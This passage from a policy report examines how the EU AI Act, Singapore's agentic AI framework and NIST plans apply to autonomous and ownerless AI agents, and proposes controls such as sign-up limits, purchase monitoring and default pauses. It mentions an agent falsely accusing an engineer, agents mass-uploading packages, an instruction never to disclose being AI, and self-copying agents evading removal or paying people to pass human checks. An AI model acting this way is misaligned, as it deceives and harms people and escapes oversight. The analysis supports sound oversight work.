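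The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those used for hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The provider must design such a system so that a person can oversee it and stop it safely. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if it presents a serious risk. The deployer must also keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

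These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

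Even after those dates, those rules would mostly not apply to an agent like MJ Rathbun if its owner lived in the EU. Writing code and blog posts isn't on the high-risk list, and someone who runs an agent as a hobby isn't a deployer. The owner might still count as a provider, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use. That would matter mainly for the Act's transparency rules, which also cover systems that aren't high-risk. A provider must ensure that people dealing directly with an AI system know that it is AI, unless this is obvious. An owner who counts as a provider could break this rule by copying OpenClaw's sample instruction never to identify as AI in public.

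A consultant who runs a blogging agent for work in the EU is a deployer. If the agent publishes text to inform the public on a matter of public interest, the consultant must disclose that AI generated it. This duty doesn't apply if a human has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The law therefore distinguishes between attended and unattended blogs, but it requires only a label on the unattended ones, which would not have corrected the false accusation against the engineer.

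The Act also puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models. Those with the most capable models must assess serious risks and report serious incidents. Authorities can therefore question a company about its model, but these duties don't require the company to monitor every agent that customers build with the model.

Ownerless agents expose different gaps in these rules. An anonymous business owner has the same duties as any other deployer, but authorities can't enforce them without knowing who the owner is. An owner who has died can't monitor the agent. If a company has sealed a high-risk agent in hardware with no way to stop it, authorities can find the company but can't make it regain control. Under the postponed rules, however, the company would have broken the law by launching a high-risk system without a stop function. For agents of this kind, the duty to include a stop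 function has to apply before launch, because the company may be unable to obey a later order to stop the agent.

### Singapore's framework for organisations

Singapore's framework deals directly with agents but is voluntary. The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) announced it on 22 January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). IMDA issued version 1.5 in May after more than 60 companies commented. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents whether or not they follow the framework.

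The framework recommends that organisations assess and limit risks in advance, make people accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It says each agent should have its own identity, tied to a supervising agent, a human user or a department, and a central system should keep track of them all. This would prevent a company's agents from becoming ownerless. When an employee leaves, the company could use the system to find the agents they set up, then reassign those agents or remove their access.

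The framework was written for organisations, not for individuals such as a student with an OpenClaw agent. The OpenClaw case study partly fills this gap by advising individuals not to use the agent for financial transactions or sensitive personal data. It also warns against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods, especially if it can run commands or use accounts. That warning conflicts with the main reason for having an unattended agent, and a hobbyist can ignore it without penalty.

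Neither document explains what anyone should do about an agent that no longer has an owner. Their recommendations assume an organisation or user who can choose the agent's permissions, read its logs and respond to a warning. A host could adopt some of the technical controls, but the framework does not require it to.

### NIST's plans for agent identity

NIST, the American standards agency, is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outline a possible project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The draft imposes no requirements. They invited comments until 2 April 2026 on how to link an agent's act to human authorisation, how to make logs tamper-proof, and how to limit permissions when nobody can predict everything the agent will need to do. NIST's Center for AI Standards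 and Innovation separately sought information on securing agents.

SCIM, one of the standards under consideration, lets organisations create, update and revoke identities across many systems automatically. A company could use it to withdraw an agent's access everywhere when a project ends, without relying on someone to remember each account. The proposed project would build such examples in a laboratory with commercially available products and publish a practical guide.

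Booth and colleagues limit the first stage of their project to agents inside enterprises, where organisations have more control. They exclude external agents from untrusted sources, and say that later stages could cover public-facing agents and those of individuals. The project therefore doesn't yet cover a hobbyist's agent or an ownerless one from an untrusted source.

The same agent can be an enterprise agent to one company and an untrusted outsider to another, as OpenAI's agents were to OpenAI and to RubyGems. Better identity management might have helped OpenAI discover sooner what its agents had done. But RubyGems still would not have known whose agents were uploading the packages unless OpenAI's systems had identified them to outsiders.

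### Duties that don't depend on finding the owner

Qu and colleagues argue that rules tied to a place or a legal entity become less effective when agents can move between hosts and countries. They suggest shaping the environment agents operate in, for example by making fully automated participation more costly, monitoring unusual purchases of computing power, and using checks that distinguish people from programs. Obstacles to sign-up slow the creation of new copies, and monitoring can speed up their removal. Together these measures could lead to an agent's copies being removed faster than it can make them, even if nobody knows who launched it.

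#### Limits on automated sign-up

Closing sign-ups, as RubyGems did, also shuts out ordinary programmers. A permanent limit on how many packages a new account can submit would be less disruptive. OpenAI's agents submitted more than 2,000 packages over two days. With a limit of five a day, they would have needed at least 200 new accounts, and a burst of 200 sign-ups is easier to notice than a package with an odd name. Few genuine newcomers publish more than five packages in a day, and the limit would not require identity documents.

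It would still inconvenience some open-source projects, because automated tools may publish dozens of related packages at once. A platform could exempt established accounts, but agents might then try to steal or buy them.

Tests that try to exclude every program can block lawful automation that many services depend on, such as bots that update software or post weather warnings, and visual puzzles can keep out people with disabilities. An agent with money may also be able to get past the test. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a marketplace where agents can hire people for tasks in the physical world. An agent could presumably pay someone to complete a human check too.

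#### Monitoring unusual purchases

A cloud host could look for customers who start servers in many regions, copy the same program to each one and pay from a cryptocurrency wallet. This is less intrusive than inspecting content because the host wouldn't have to read the program's files. However, a new company whose app suddenly becomes popular may behave in much the same way.

False alarms would be common because self-copying agents are rare. Suppose 100 of a host's million customers are such agents. If its monitoring detects 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the other customers, it will flag 90 agents and about 10,000 other customers.

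| | Customers | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying agents | 100 | 90 |
| Everyone else | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged accounts would belong to such an agent, so automatic shutdown would harm about 111 ordinary customers for each agent it stopped. The host could instead ask the customer to confirm the purchase, delay only the additional servers, and shut machines down if it also had evidence of harm. An agent might confirm the purchase itself, but the delay would still slow its copying.

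Monitoring also requires hosts to cooperate. An agent that starts one server with each of 20 hosts looks ordinary to each of them. The hosts could detect it by pooling their records, but the shared database would reveal a great deal about their lawful customers' business.

#### Identity checks at payment

Payment is a useful place for a check because a self-funding agent has to buy its model calls and computing from someone. A law could require sellers to identify customers who spend above a set amount, including those who pay in cryptocurrency. A model running nonstop at a dollar an hour would cost about $730 a month, so a $100 monthly threshold would cover it but exempt a student who spends $20 on a small experiment.

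An agent could avoid that threshold by dividing its spending among eight accounts. Sellers would then have to look for linked accounts and collect more information about everyone. A threshold also affects people with good reasons to pay anonymously, such as a journalist using a model to analyse leaked documents. As with registries, a dishonest owner can hire someone else to pass the check. An agent that runs a model with public weights on a home computer may never reach the threshold.

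The check would help most with high-spending agents whose owners aren't trying to hide. If one caused damage, investigators could get the owner's name from the seller. For low-spending agents such as MJ Rathbun, limits on new accounts and prompt responses to complaints would intrude less on the public's privacy than the check would.

#### A default that stops abandoned agents

Open-source maintainers can't verify their users, and a legal duty to do so could end many volunteer projects. But maintainers can choose safer defaults with little effort. For example, a framework could pause scheduled work if the owner hasn't replied for 14 days, much like the renewal rule suggested for registries. This would extend IMDA's advice on unreachable supervisors from single actions to the whole schedule.

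A default pause would stop an abandoned agent within two weeks without collecting anyone's identity. It would sometimes interrupt lawful work, such as a sensor project that runs all summer, so owners would need a way to set a longer period in advance. Anyone could remove the pause from their own copy of the code, but it would at least cover owners who never made plans for their agent.
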